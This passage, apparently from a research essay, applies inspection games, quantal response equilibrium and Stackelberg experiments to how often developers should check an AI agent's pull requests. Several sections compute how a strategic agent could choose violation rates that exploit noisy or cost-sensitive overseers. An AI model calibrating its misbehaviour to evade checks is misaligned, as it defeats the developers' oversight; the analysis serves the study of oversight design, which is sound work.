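Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer object that the fragility results hold only if the follower is completely certain about a move it hasn't seen. In practice, the follower will have some doubt about the leader's rationality, preferences or beliefs. That doubt gives checking some value, which gives the leader a reason to influence what the follower finds.

Maggi (1999), in *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information*, had already added this kind of doubt to Bagwell's noisy game. In Maggi's model, the leader knows something about itself that the follower doesn't. For example, a firm might know its own production costs and choose a larger quantity when they are low. The follower can predict what each type of leader will do but not which type it is facing, so even a noisy report is informative. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report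 Maggi's conclusion that when the noise is small, the outcome must be close to the Stackelberg one, except possibly over a range of types that all act alike. They expect the same device to work when observation is costly.

However, a rational follower pays for a check only if it is worth more than c, and a tiny doubt makes it worth very little. The firms' game shows roughly how much doubt is needed. Suppose the follower thinks the leader has probability d of being a stubborn type that always produces the large quantity. If every other leader produces the normal quantity, a check saves the follower 1 with probability d, so it is worth d. When d is below c, the equilibrium without checks survives.

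When the doubt d is above the checking cost c, the equilibrium without checks disappears, because the follower would check every time and an ordinary leader would then prefer the large quantity. The stand-firm equilibrium also disappears, because it requires the leader to choose the large quantity with a probability of only c. Only the give-way equilibrium remains, in which the follower checks 75% of the time and an ordinary leader gets the full Stackelberg payoff. At a cost of 0.05, for example, the equilibrium without checks survives a 4% doubt but not a 6% doubt.

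The doubt also has to be about whether the leader did what the follower expects. If the follower suspected that the leader could produce only the normal quantity, it would still have no reason to check, since it already expects that quantity. A developer probably has more to be unsure about than a rival firm does, because she may not know whether the agent responds to checks at all. But she will check only where her doubt is large enough to justify the cost.

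The follower's doubts matter less if it has no choice about looking. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer also solve the firms' game for a follower that sees the leader's move with a fixed probability it doesn't control. The leader always produces the normal quantity when this probability is below 2/3. When it is above 3/4, the leader always produces the large quantity and keeps its whole advantage, although in equilibrium the follower learns nothing from looking. Between the two thresholds, the leader randomizes, and a follower that sees the move earns 10/3 on average, while one that doesn't earns 8/3. The difference, 2/3, is also the most a follower with a choice would ever pay to check. A company rule that makes developers open a random share of an agent's changes would be an arrangement of this kind.

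### Paying to simulate an AI agent

The costly leader game applies directly to AI agents. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that an AI agent's source code determines how it behaves, so someone could predict its behaviour by analysing the code or running a copy in a simulated environment. In the paper's model, Bob strategically chooses a robot to act for him, knowing that Alice may pay a fixed cost to simulate the robot before she deals with it.

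If Alice can predict the robot's source of randomness, she can use pure-strategy simulation to learn exactly what the robot will do. Otherwise, she is limited to mixed-strategy simulation and learns only the probabilities. Against a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors at random, pure-strategy simulation would let her win every time, while mixed-strategy simulation would be useless. Predicting an action exactly is as good for Alice as seeing one the robot has already taken, and Kovařík and colleagues note that pure-strategy simulation is the same setting as Várdy's costly leader game.

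Their main example is a trust game, with payoffs in thousands of dollars and Alice's given first:

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Bob is better off with a robot that defects, so Alice walks out and both get nothing. Earlier work by Kovařík and others showed that pure-strategy simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both of them. In it, Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes trusts blindly, and Bob's robot sometimes defects. The inspection game formulas give the rates. Defecting gains Bob 80 if Alice trusts blindly and loses him 20 if she simulates, so she simulates 80/(80 + 20) = 80% of the time. A defection costs Alice 100, so the robot defects with probability c/100, where c is the cost of simulation in thousands of dollars. If simulation costs $2,000, the robot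 defects 2% of the time.

At that price, Alice earns $17,600 on average and Bob earns $20,000. As the price rises, she keeps simulating 80% of the time until it reaches about $16,700, and above that she walks out. Below that cutoff, each $1 increase in the price lowers her average earnings by $1.20, because she pays more to simulate and also meets more robots that defect. Bob's average stays at $20,000 until the price passes the cutoff, and then falls to zero.

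Mixed-strategy simulation, which shows Alice the robot's probabilities, doesn't help in this game. If Bob offered a robot that always cooperates, he would be tempted to replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time, since Alice would still trust it after seeing the probabilities. She has already paid for the simulation when she decides whether to trust the robot, so Bob can lower the cooperation rate to 100/120, or about 83%, the lowest rate at which she would still trust it. At that rate, she expects to gain nothing by trusting the robot, so she can't recover the cost of simulating it. She therefore doesn't simulate, and she walks out, as in the original game.

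*Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) proved that a leader whose probabilities the follower can see does at least as well as in the simultaneous game. If simulation were free and Alice trusted the robot when indifferent, Bob would earn about $33,300 on average from the 83% robot. He would lose all of that if simulation had any positive price, so his commitment is as fragile as the leader's in a contest.

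Kovařík and colleagues generalise this failure in a theorem. If the robot sees Alice's move before it acts, mixed-strategy simulation never adds an equilibrium that is better for both sides. The theorem assumes that the robot never picks a response when another would be better for both players. A robot that sees her move can punish her whenever she does anything other than what Bob wants, pushing her payoff down to what she could have guaranteed herself without simulating. That leaves her no gain to justify simulating. Many real agents act after seeing what their user has done, such as which files she has let them access.

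The distinction between the two kinds of simulation also matters for overseers. Testing a model many times gives an estimate of how often it misbehaves, like learning the robot's probabilities. Reading a finished pull request shows what the agent did in that case. In the trust game, only information about the particular action is worth paying for.

Mixed-strategy simulation can help if Alice has a safer way of trusting the robot. Suppose she can trust it partially. If it then cooperates, she and Bob each earn 10, and if it defects, she loses 25 and Bob earns 25. The robot can't tell partial trust from full trust. Bob can now lower the cooperation rate only to about 88%, because below that Alice would switch from full to partial trust after simulating, which would leave him worse off. In one equilibrium, Bob usually offers the 88% robot but sometimes one that always defects, and Alice either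 simulates or trusts partially without simulating.

With these payoffs and a simulation price of $2,000, Bob offers the always-defecting robot 8% of the time, and Alice simulates 31% of the time. She earns about $3,400 on average and he earns about $17,200. As the price rises, Bob offers that robot more often, but Alice still simulates 31% of the time, until the equilibrium disappears at about $4,800. A second theorem extends the result to a broad class of games with degrees of trust, provided that Bob gains enough when Alice trusts fully and his robot cooperates.

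Simulation doesn't guarantee these gains. Every equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when mixed-strategy simulation becomes available, so Alice could still walk out. Kovařík and colleagues also prove that deciding whether simulation adds a better equilibrium is NP-hard in general, so no known method does this efficiently for every large game.

More information can even make both sides worse off. Suppose Bob has to keep his share of the profits in a password-protected account. If Alice could predict the robot's exact choices, she could work out the password and take the money, so Bob would refuse to cooperate. If she could see only the probabilities of those choices, a randomly generated password would be safe.

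Kovařík and colleagues treat the cost of simulation as fixed, but point out that Bob may be able to influence it. If he wants to exploit Alice, he can hide how the robot works. If he wants her trust, he can make the robot easier to analyse or pay part of her costs. They doubt he could reduce the cost to zero, because she would always be tempted to analyse the robot less thoroughly than she could and keep some of the subsidy.

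## What does quantal response equilibrium predict as checking gets dearer?

A fully rational developer keeps reading 25% of changes whether a check costs 1 or 8. That prediction assumes both players switch completely to whichever action is even slightly better. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, replaced this all-or-nothing response with a gradual one. In the inspection game, the check rate then falls as the cost of a check, c, rises.

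### Choosing the better option more often

The idea comes from psychology. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace it to experiments in which people judged which of two lights or sounds was more intense. People's answers followed the difference in intensity, but with some randomness when the difference was small. Economists put expected payoffs in place of intensities. In the most common version, called logit, a person picks one of two options with probability

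σ(λx) = 1/(1 + e^(−λx))

where x is how much better that option is than the other, and λ is the person's precision. When λ is zero, every choice is a coin toss. As λ grows without limit, the person always picks the better option. At λ = 1, she picks an option that is better by 1 about 73% of the time, and one that is better by 3 about 95% of the time. She picks an option that is worse by 1 the other 27% of the time. If the two options are equally good, she picks each half the time at any precision.

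Precision, λ, depends on the units of the payoffs, since multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten. It can also differ between groups of people, and Goeree and colleagues warn that a λ that fits one experiment may not fit another with different subjects and payments. The values of λ below are therefore illustrations, not estimates of how precisely developers choose.

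Choices can look random even when people make no mistakes. Logit choice also arises if each option's payoff includes a random term, with a particular distribution, that the person knows but the modeller doesn't. For example, a developer who is in a hurry one day and has time to spare the next would look inconsistent to someone who recorded only how burdensome she finds checking on average.

A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a pair of choice probabilities, each a noisy reply to the other. Both players make errors, and each correctly anticipates how often the other will err.

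### The falling check rate

In the inspection game, checking is better than accepting unread by qD − c, and violating is better than complying by g − p(g + f). With logit choice, the two rates must satisfy

p = σ(λ(qD − c))

q = σ(λ(g − p(g + f)))

Suppose again that D = 10, g = 1 and f = 3, and that λ = 1 for both sides. At c = 4, the fully rational check rate of 25% is no longer an equilibrium. It would leave the agent indifferent, so the agent would violate half the time. A check would then gain the developer 1 on average, so she would check 73% of the time. In equilibrium, the developer checks p = 40% of the time and the agent violates q = 36% of the time, even though at those rates a check loses the developer about 0.4 on average and a violation loses the agent about 0.6.

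| Cost of a check (c) | Check rate, fully rational | Check rate, QRE | Violation rate, fully rational | Violation rate, QRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 66% | 10% | 16% |
| 2 | 25% | 56% | 20% | 22% |
| 4 | 25% | 40% | 40% | 36% |
| 6 | 25% | 26% | 60% | 49% |
| 8 | 25% | 13% | 80% | 61% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 100% | 72% |

These figures ignore the developer's option of rejecting changes without reading them. If B = 40, as before, she would almost never choose that option at checking costs up to 8, because it is so much worse than accepting changes unread.

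The developer checks more often than the fully rational rate when the cost of checking, c, is low, and less often when it is high. The two rates cross at c = 6.1, where she checks 25% of the time (p = 25%). At that rate the agent is indifferent, so q must be 50% and a check prevents an expected harm of 5. A developer with λ = 1 checks as little as 25% of the time only when a check costs her ln 3, or about 1.1, more than the harm it prevents. The cost at the crossing is therefore 5 + 1.1 = 6.1.

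Differentiating both equations with respect to c gives the slope of the check rate:

dp/dc = −λp(1 − p) / (1 + λ²p(1 − p)q(1 − q)D(g + f))

The slope is negative at every positive λ. The numerator is how the developer would react to a higher cost if the agent's behaviour stayed fixed. The second term in the denominator comes from the agent's reaction. When she checks less, the agent violates more, which makes checks more valuable, so she cuts back less than she otherwise would. At c = 4 and λ = 1, the denominator is about 3.2, so the agent's reaction removes more than two-thirds of the fall in checking.

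If the cost of checking, c, rises from 4 to 5, the check rate falls from 40% to 32% when the agent adjusts how often it violates, but from 40% to 19% when the agent keeps violating 36% of the time. So the same noisy overseer should react more sharply to the cost of checking when the AI has a fixed error rate than when it is strategic. An experiment with a non-strategic AI could therefore overstate how far checking of a strategic one would fall.

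### How precision changes the curve

As λ grows, the numerator of the slope grows with λ and the denominator with λ², so the slope shrinks to zero and the flat line returns. At the other extreme, when λ is close to zero, the developer hardly notices what a check costs, and the slope is again close to zero. The check rate falls fastest at intermediate precision:

| Cost of a check (c) | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | Fully rational |
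|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 66% | 31% | 25% |
| 2 | 57% | 56% | 29% | 25% |
| 4 | 52% | 40% | 26% | 25% |
| 6 | 47% | 26% | 24% | 25% |
| 8 | 42% | 13% | 22% | 25% |

If the checking rate barely changes as checking gets more expensive, people could be choosing very carefully or barely considering the payoffs. The rate itself shows which, because it stays near 25% for careful choosers and near 50% for careless ones.

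So far λ has been a fixed trait. *Endogenous quantal response equilibrium* (Friedman, 2020) instead lets each player choose her precision λ, with a larger deduction from her payoff for a higher λ. This seems natural for a developer, who might think harder about whether to read a change when more is at stake. If her λ varied with c, checking could fall more or less steeply than in any single column of the table.

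*Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) derives a limit on precision from the way people learn. When each side keeps replying to the other's latest rate, greater precision makes both react more strongly, and in some games the rates never settle. The paper treats the highest precision at which they still settle as the barrier to learning. In the inspection game, a small disturbance dies out only if the second term in the denominator above is less than 1. At c = 4, this requires a λ below about 0.66. At λ = 1 the term is 2.2, and players who looked only at the latest rate would overshoot each other, in a noisier version of the cycle that Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe. Players who averaged over a longer record could still settle at the QRE.

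### What holds without the logit formula

Quantal response equilibrium predicts that the check rate falls as checking becomes more expensive. This holds for the logit formula and for any other smooth rule under which each player chooses an option more often as it becomes relatively better.

Quantal response equilibrium also limits how often the developer can check if we add the assumption that each player usually picks the better option and splits evenly when the two are equal. The developer then checks more than half the time exactly when q is above c/D, and the agent violates more than half the time exactly when p is below 25%. At c = 4, the check rate can't be below 25%, because q would then be above 50%, which is more than c/D, and the developer would check more than half the time. The same argument works at every cost below 5. At every cost between 5 and 10, it instead rules out check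 rates above 50%.

QRE therefore predicts excessive checking at low costs regardless of λ, but whether it predicts insufficient checking at high costs depends on λ. At λ = 0.1, for example, the developer still checks 42% of the time at c = 8. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* builds a general theory from conditions of this kind and works out its predictions for almost all games with two players and two options each.

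These conditions are needed because QRE can fit any behaviour if the random disturbances are unrestricted, as Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*. Goeree and colleagues reply that the standard assumption, that each option's disturbance is drawn independently from the same distribution, is enough to rule out some behaviour in games like these.

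### Penalties work again

An own-payoff effect is a change in a player's behaviour caused by that player's own payoffs, where a mixed equilibrium predicts no change. The effect of c on the developer's check rate is one example. Goeree and colleagues describe another from matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. With symmetric payoffs, both players choose heads half the time. If the matcher's prize for a match on heads rises from 2 to 10, the matcher still chooses heads half the time in the Nash equilibrium, because that keeps the opponent indifferent. But in laboratory experiments with people in both roles, matchers chose heads more often than tails.

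QRE predicts the same kind of effect for the agent's penalty. At c = 4 and λ = 1, raising the penalty f from 3 to 9 cuts the violation rate from 36% to 26%, while the check rate falls from 40% to 20%. Tsebelis's claim that penalties don't affect crime holds only in the limit of perfect precision. His point about the police still partly holds, because the developer checks less when the penalty is larger, which weakens the deterrent.

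If a tool makes checking easier and cuts c from 4 to 1, quantal response equilibrium predicts that the developer's check rate rises from 40% to 66% and violations fall from 36% to 16%. The fully rational model also predicts fewer violations, but no increase in checking.

### Why errors restore the value of commitment

When both players are fully rational, a small cost of observing the leader's move can eliminate the leader's advantage. *The Fragility of Commitment* found that the advantage returns under quantal response equilibrium.

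In a simple market, two firms produce at no cost and sell at a price of 12 minus their total output. If they choose their quantities simultaneously, each produces 4 and earns 16. If one firm leads and the follower sees its quantity for free, the leader produces 6, the follower produces 3, and the leader earns 18, so commitment is worth 2 to the leader. If seeing the quantity costs anything, the follower never looks, and fully rational firms each produce 4 again.

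To bring in errors, treat each decision as a separate logit choice. The follower decides whether to look, and then how much to produce. McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, define an equilibrium for sequential games in this way, which they call agent QRE. If the follower looks with probability p, the leader's best quantity is

12/(3 − p)

which rises from 4 when the follower never looks to 6 when it always does. A noisy leader doesn't hit that quantity exactly. Its output scatters around it with variance 1/(λ(2 − p)).

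The scatter gives the follower something to learn. If the leader produces one unit more than expected, the follower's best reply is half a unit lower, and failing to adjust costs it the square of that, or 0.25. On average, looking is worth a quarter of the variance. Putting this value into the logit formula gives

p = σ(1/(4(2 − p)) − λc)

At λ = 1 and c = 0.1, the follower looks 52% of the time. The leader then produces 4.8 on average and gains 1.3 from moving first, about two-thirds of the full value of commitment. At c = 1, the follower looks 30% of the time and the leader gains 0.8. At c = 2, the follower looks 13% of the time and the leader gains 0.4.

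The leader's errors account for only part of this. At c = 1, looking is worth only about 0.15 to the follower, far less than its cost, but the follower still looks 30% of the time by mistake. The leader benefits just as much from these mistaken looks as from sensible ones. The leader's errors give the follower a reason to look, as Morgan and Várdy had found luck does in tournaments such as the long jump. The follower's own errors lead to additional looking, which continues even when looking costs more than it is worth.

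At any fixed λ, the leader keeps most of its advantage as c approaches zero. But if c is fixed above zero, the advantage disappears as λ grows without limit, as the fully rational model predicts. For example, when λ is 100 and c is 0.1, the follower almost never looks. A small cost of looking therefore removes the advantage of commitment only when people choose precisely enough to respond to that cost.

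In the game from Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, the leader chooses between a normal and a large quantity instead of from a continuous range, and errors help determine which equilibrium the firms reach. The game has one equilibrium without checks and two with checks whenever c is below 2/3. At λ = 3 and c = 0.1, there is only one QRE, in which the follower checks 83% of the time, and the leader produces the large quantity 69% of the time and earns 6.6. At c = 0.5, there is again only one, but the follower checks just 19% of the time, and the leader almost always produces the normal quantity and earns 6.0, the same as when the follower can't look.

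So a higher checking cost can move the players from an equilibrium with checks to one with almost none. Multiple equilibria can return at higher precision, but McKelvey and Palfrey found that in almost all sequential games, following the logit solution from random choice as λ rises selects a single fully rational equilibrium. At c = 0.1, this path leads towards the give-way equilibrium, in which the leader keeps its whole advantage.

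The pull request is simpler because an unread change counts as accepted. Again, it makes no difference that the agent has already finished. Once the developer sees a violation, she would lose 10 by accepting it, so at λ = 1 she would almost never do so. The falling check rates in the inspection game therefore also apply to a committed action.

### An agent that commits against a noisy overseer

In a QRE, both sides make errors and neither can commit to a strategy in advance. In a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium, a fully rational leader commits to the strategy that earns it the most, given how a noisy follower's errors vary with that strategy. Černý remarks in the thesis *Commitment and Coordination in Boundedly Rational Interactions* that full rationality is a poor assumption about people but still has merits for the machine in a human–machine interaction. An AI agent with a settled policy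 and a human overseer might fit this model as leader and follower, provided that training has made the policy good at earning reward under the checks the agent actually faces.

A leader who ignores the follower's errors can do badly. *Computing Quantal Stackelberg Equilibrium in Extensive-Form Games* (Černý, Lisý and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the follower can either end the game at once, which gives the leader 18 and the follower 14, or continue. If the follower continues, the leader can make a generous move, which gives the leader 12 and the follower 16, or a harsh one, which after a sensible reply gives the leader −8 and the follower 11. A rational follower therefore ends the game as long as the leader commits to being generous less than 60% of the time.

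A noisy follower sometimes continues anyway. At λ = 0.83, this is rare enough that the leader does best by always being harsh, which earns about 16. At λ = 0.33, it is common enough that the leader does best by always being generous, which earns about 14. Being generous just under 60% of the time is optimal against a rational follower, but at both values of λ it earns only about 11, close to the worst the leader can do.

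The agent in the inspection game is in a similar position. Against a fully rational developer with c = 4, it violates just under 40% of the time, and she never checks. A developer with λ = 1 would check 48% of the time if the agent violated 39% of the time, and the agent would lose 0.35 per change on average. It therefore has to stay well below the threshold. It chooses q to maximise

q(g − p(g + f)), where p = σ(λ(qD − c))

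At c = 4, the best rate is 17.6%. The developer then checks about 10% of changes, and the agent gains 0.11 per change, compared with nearly 0.4 against a fully rational developer.

| Cost of a check (c) | Violation rate against a fully rational overseer | Violation rate against a noisy overseer (λ = 1) | Noisy overseer's check rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | just under 10% | 0% | 27% |
| 2 | just under 20% | 5% | 18% |
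| 4 | just under 40% | 18% | 10% |
| 6 | just under 60% | 33% | 6% |
| 8 | just under 80% | 49% | 4% |

The developer benefits from her own errors. At c = 4, she loses about 2 per change in harm and checks combined, half of what a fully rational developer loses to an agent that commits. At c = 1, she would still check 27% of changes by mistake if the agent never violated, even though each check would lose her 1. That is more than the 25% needed to deter the agent, so the agent complies. Her mistaken checks work like a commitment, though she hasn't announced a check rate or tried to deter anything. At λ = 1, they deter every violation as long as c is below about 1.1.

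The roles can also be reversed, with a fully rational overseer announcing a check rate to a noisy agent. Against a fully rational agent, she should check just over 25% of changes at any cost up to 40. A noisy agent's compliance rises gradually with the check rate, so the best rate depends on the cost of checking. With λ = 1 for the agent, her best announced rate is 89% at c = 1, 63% at c = 4 and 44% at c = 8. Commitment also helps her less against a noisy agent. At c = 4, she loses 3.2 per change on average, compared with 3.7 in the QRE without commitment and about 1 if she commits against a fully rational agent.

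### How much depends on logit at low violation rates

The choice of formula matters most when violations are rare, and the checking rate in that range is what an agent that commits cares about. The general definition used by Černý and colleagues allows many formulas. The follower, here the overseer, assigns each action a value, which may be misjudged, and chooses each action with a probability proportional to some positive, increasing function of its value. Logit is the case in which the function is exponential.

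Replacing logit with probit, which assumes normally distributed disturbances, changes little. If the two curves have the same slope where the overseer is indifferent between checking and not checking, the agent's best violation rate at c = 4 rises from 17.6% to 17.8%. At c = 1, the overseer still checks 27% of the time when there are no violations, so the agent still complies.

But both formulas look only at the difference in payoffs. They treat a check that can never find anything as the same size of mistake as any other check that loses 1 on average. An overseer who was confident that the agent never misbehaved might not check at all. Suppose that she instead compares the expected harm qD with the cost c as a ratio, in the spirit of an older rule due to the psychologist Duncan Luce:

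p = (qD)^k / ((qD)^k + c^k)

Here k serves as the precision. She again checks half the time when qD equals c, but her check rate goes to zero as violations become rare. With k = 4, which matches the slope of the logit curve at c = 4, the agent's best violation rate at that cost is 19%, close to the logit answer. At c = 1, however, it is about 5% instead of zero, because under this rule the agent always gains from violating if it does so rarely enough, however low the cost of checking.

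The prediction that a committed agent stays well below c/D holds under all three formulas. Complete deterrence at low costs depends on how often people keep checking an agent they have never caught, which an experiment would have to measure.

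## Do people pay to look at a move that has already been made?

Quantal response equilibrium predicts that some followers will pay to see a leader's move even when a fully rational follower never would. Morgan and Várdy (2004) tested this in *An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, where followers could pay to see what the leader had done. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, leaders kept the advantage of moving first when looking was cheap but lost it when looking was expensive.

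The result at low costs contradicts the most pessimistic prediction, that even a tiny price for looking eliminates the leader's advantage. That advantage lasts only if enough followers look, so some people probably paid for information that is worthless in the pure equilibrium.

### Did looking fade or stop?

We can't tell from the leaders' earnings how the price of looking changed how often people looked. Two very different patterns of looking would produce the same earnings, as the firms' game from Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer shows.

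If every pair of firms plays the give-way equilibrium while looking is cheap and the equilibrium without checks once looking is expensive, the check rate stays at 75% and then drops to zero, and the leader's earnings drop from 7 to 6.

Suppose the share of followers who look, p, falls smoothly from 90% to 60% as the price rises, and followers who don't look produce the normal quantity. A leader that produces the large quantity then earns 4 + 3p on average, which falls from 6.7 to 5.8. The normal quantity always earns it 6, so producing the large quantity goes from earning 0.7 more to earning 0.2 less, even though most followers still look.

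Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer study the leader's advantage and don't give the check rate at each cost. They read the laboratory evidence as showing that play moves towards the equilibrium that preserves the advantage, as long as the cost or noise isn't too large. In that equilibrium, the check rate doesn't change with the cost. But quantal response equilibrium also predicts that leaders do well at low costs and badly at high ones, with a check rate that falls as the cost rises. Their summary is therefore evidence against the equilibrium without checks at low costs, but it is consistent with either a flat or a falling check rate.

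The result at high costs also does not apply directly to pull requests. In the firms' game, a leader that nobody watches loses its advantage because followers respond with the normal quantity. A developer who stops reading might keep accepting the agent's work. An agent that knew this would violate every time and be better off than before, just as the leading firm would earn 10 from the normal quantity if followers gave way without looking. The leader's loss more closely matches what happens to an agent when the developer responds to expensive checks by rejecting unread work.

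### A free look that is sometimes wrong

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's claim that even slight noise destroys the leader's advantage. Followers received a free report of the move the leader had already made, so the experiment measures whether people use such information, not whether they would buy it.

The game resembles the one with two firms. The payoffs, in German marks, were as follows, with the leader's first:

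| | Follower: normal | Follower: small |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: normal | 3.20, 4.80 | 6.40, 3.20 |
| Leader: large | 1.60, 0.80 | 4.80, 2.40 |

If neither side can see the other's choice, both should produce the normal quantity, and the leader earns 3.20. If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, the leader should produce the large quantity and earn 4.80. To keep concerns about fairness from deciding the result, Huck and Müller chose payoffs with no equal split and with about the same inequality in both outcomes. They called the choices "left" and "right" in the instructions and didn't mention firms.

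Each leader committed to a move by writing it on a sticker and sticking it inside an envelope. The leader then drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the wrong one on the outside. They sealed the envelope and passed it to a follower, who wrote down a reply and then opened it. In the treatment without noise, the follower read the leader's choice from a decision sheet.

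Forty economics students took part in each of three treatments, with no noise, 1% noise and 10% noise. They kept the same role for all five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. Because play with 10% noise was still changing in the fifth round, Huck and Müller ran another session at that level with 22 people and ten rounds.

| Treatment | Leaders choosing large, first round | Last round | All rounds | Leader's average earnings (marks) |
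|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 75% | 70% | 77% | 4.2 |
| 1% noise | 65% | 95% | 83% | 4.4 |
| 10% noise, five rounds | 35% | 70% | 51% | 4.2 |
| 10% noise, ten rounds | 27% | 82% | 71% | 4.2 |

The last column is calculated from the share of pairs that ended in each outcome. In every treatment, leaders earned about one mark more than the 3.20 they should get without commitment. The largest possible gain was 1.60. The 3.20 is a theoretical baseline because Huck and Müller did not run a version in which followers saw nothing.

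Bagwell's pure equilibrium predicted most accurately when leaders were inexperienced. When one report in ten was wrong, most leaders started with the normal quantity, as the equilibrium predicts, but then moved away from it. In the ten-round session, all eight leaders who chose the normal quantity in the first round switched to the large one in the second, including four who had just earned the maximum of 6.40. Some switched back in the third round, but from the eighth round on, nine of the eleven leaders chose the large quantity every time. The other two, who had chosen the normal quantity in every round but the second, told the experimenters that it felt less risky, and it could never leave them with the worst payoff of 1.60.

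Here, learning led towards the Stackelberg outcome. This bears on the dispute between van Damme and Hurkens, whose selection theory favours the equilibrium near that outcome, and Oechssler and Schlag, whose learning processes mostly lead away from it. The 2000 journal version of *Perfect versus imperfect observability* covers four levels of signal quality and again finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

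Leaders used their advantage more often with 1% noise than with none. Under perfect observation, they chose the normal quantity, which was the worse option, almost a quarter of the time. Only three of these 23 choices could be explained by an earlier follower who had refused to give way. Huck and Müller attribute this to boredom, since the game was so simple that some people seemed to try the other option for a change, while handling the envelopes kept the others attentive. They also mention that some leaders may have wanted to even out the earnings.

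### Why the followers were right to believe the reports

In Bagwell's pure equilibrium, followers ignore the report and always produce the normal quantity. But when the report was "large" in the three noisy sessions, real followers produced the normal quantity only 16 times, or about 8% of the time. Without noise, followers did so after 10% of large choices, so they seem to have treated a noisy report much like a direct view of the move.

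Like simple trust, the mixed equilibrium near the Stackelberg outcome requires followers to reply to a report of "large" with the small quantity. The two differ after a report of "normal". In the mixed equilibrium, the leader produces the large quantity so often that half of all "normal" reports are mistakes. The follower should therefore disbelieve many of them, replying with the small quantity 49% of the time at 1% noise and 37.5% of the time at 10% noise.

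Followers actually did this after 4 of 18 "normal" reports with 1% noise and after 10 of 84 with 10% noise. They believed the report far more often than they would in equilibrium, and they were right to, since only 10 of the 102 "normal" reports across every round of the three noisy sessions were false. So few were false because leaders chose the normal quantity much more often than they would in equilibrium.

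Huck and Müller tested the equilibrium only on the final rounds, when play had settled down. They could not reject the hypothesis that leaders chose the large quantity at the equilibrium rate, which is 99% with 1% noise and 90% with 10% noise. This only weakly supports the equilibrium, because the test with 10% noise had just eleven leaders. With so few, it would usually fail to reject the equilibrium rate even if the true rate were 70%. They could reject the hypothesis that followers always gave way after a report of "large", but not the hypothesis that followers nearly always did. The final rounds had too few "normal" reports to say much about how followers replied to them.

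The leaders' inconsistency also allows a rough estimate of what seeing their choice was worth. Suppose a follower in the treatment without noise had to reply without seeing the leader's choice. Since 77% of leaders chose the large quantity, the follower's best reply would be the small quantity, which costs the follower 1.60 marks whenever the leader has chosen the normal one. Seeing the leader's choice avoids this loss 23% of the time, so it is worth about 0.37 marks, or 13% of what followers earned per round.

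A look would have been worth nothing if the leaders had always made the same choice. With 1% noise, 13 of the 20 leaders chose the large quantity in the first round and 19 did in the fifth. By the same calculation, the value of a perfect look fell from 0.56 marks to 0.08 over those rounds.

Suppose a perfect look had cost 0.20 marks. In equilibrium, followers would buy one either never or half the time, as they would at any other price below 0.80. A follower who responded only to leaders' recent behavior would buy a look every time in the early rounds and stop near the end. If many followers stopped at once while still giving way, leaders could start to exploit them, and looking would become worthwhile again. This assumes leaders start out as they did in the experiment, which they might not if they knew looking had a price.

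These results suggest a less mysterious reason why people might pay for a look that is worthless in theory. The theory assumes that the follower already knows what the leader has done. That was false in this experiment, and the value of a look depended on how hard the leaders were to predict. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer made the same objection on general grounds, and the leaders' choices here make it possible to quantify it. A developer who can't quite predict what an agent has done is in a similar position, though the agent may be inconsistent in very different ways from economics students.

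### Leaders who may or may not be seen

In both experiments so far, followers could decide what to do about the information. Güth, Müller and Spiegel (2006), in *Noisy leadership*, instead studied a situation in which the follower sees the leader's move perfectly with some fixed probability and otherwise sees nothing.

Theory predicts that leaders' advantage rises smoothly with this probability when they can choose from a wide range of actions, as in the market where the price is 12 minus total output. When they have only two quantities to choose from, as in the firms' game, almost all of the advantage appears as the probability passes a threshold.

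Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that leaders in this experiment did at least as well when followers were more likely to see their move, roughly as theory predicts. They report the same of a bargaining experiment, *From Ultimatum to Nash Bargaining* (2006). People played both roles, and the results concern how leaders responded to being observed. Followers never had to decide whether looking was worth the trouble. The results are therefore better evidence about how a strategic agent might respond if developers had to open a random share of its changes than about how often developers would choose to open them.

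### Learning not to look

Sometimes a follower does better by refusing even a free look, as long as the leader knows about the refusal. For example, two people divide 10 euros by each naming a demand, and they get what they asked for only if the demands total 10 or less. If the second person will see the first demand, the first can ask for 9, leaving the second to choose between 1 and nothing. If the second has visibly given up the chance to see it, a demand of 9 can't influence what she asks for. She may well ask for 5, and then both would get nothing.

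In *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, Poulsen and Roos (2009) let players in a simple bargaining experiment commit to not seeing what the other side would demand. Players learned to do this, but only after a substantial time. At first they evidently preferred to see the demand, even though seeing it weakened their position.

The benefit comes entirely from the first player knowing whether the second will look. In a second version of the game, the first player didn't learn whether the second had committed to looking. In a third, the second player decided whether to look only after the first had made a demand. The first player cannot react to the decision in either of these versions, so the second player should look. Game theory treats the two as the same game, even though the second player decides at different times.

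The third version resembles a finished pull request. By the time the developer decides whether to read it, the agent can no longer respond to her decision, so she gains nothing by refusing a free look, and her only reason not to look is the price. A bargainer wants the other side to believe beforehand that the bargainer won't look, while an overseer like the developer wants the other side to believe she will look often enough to deter violations.

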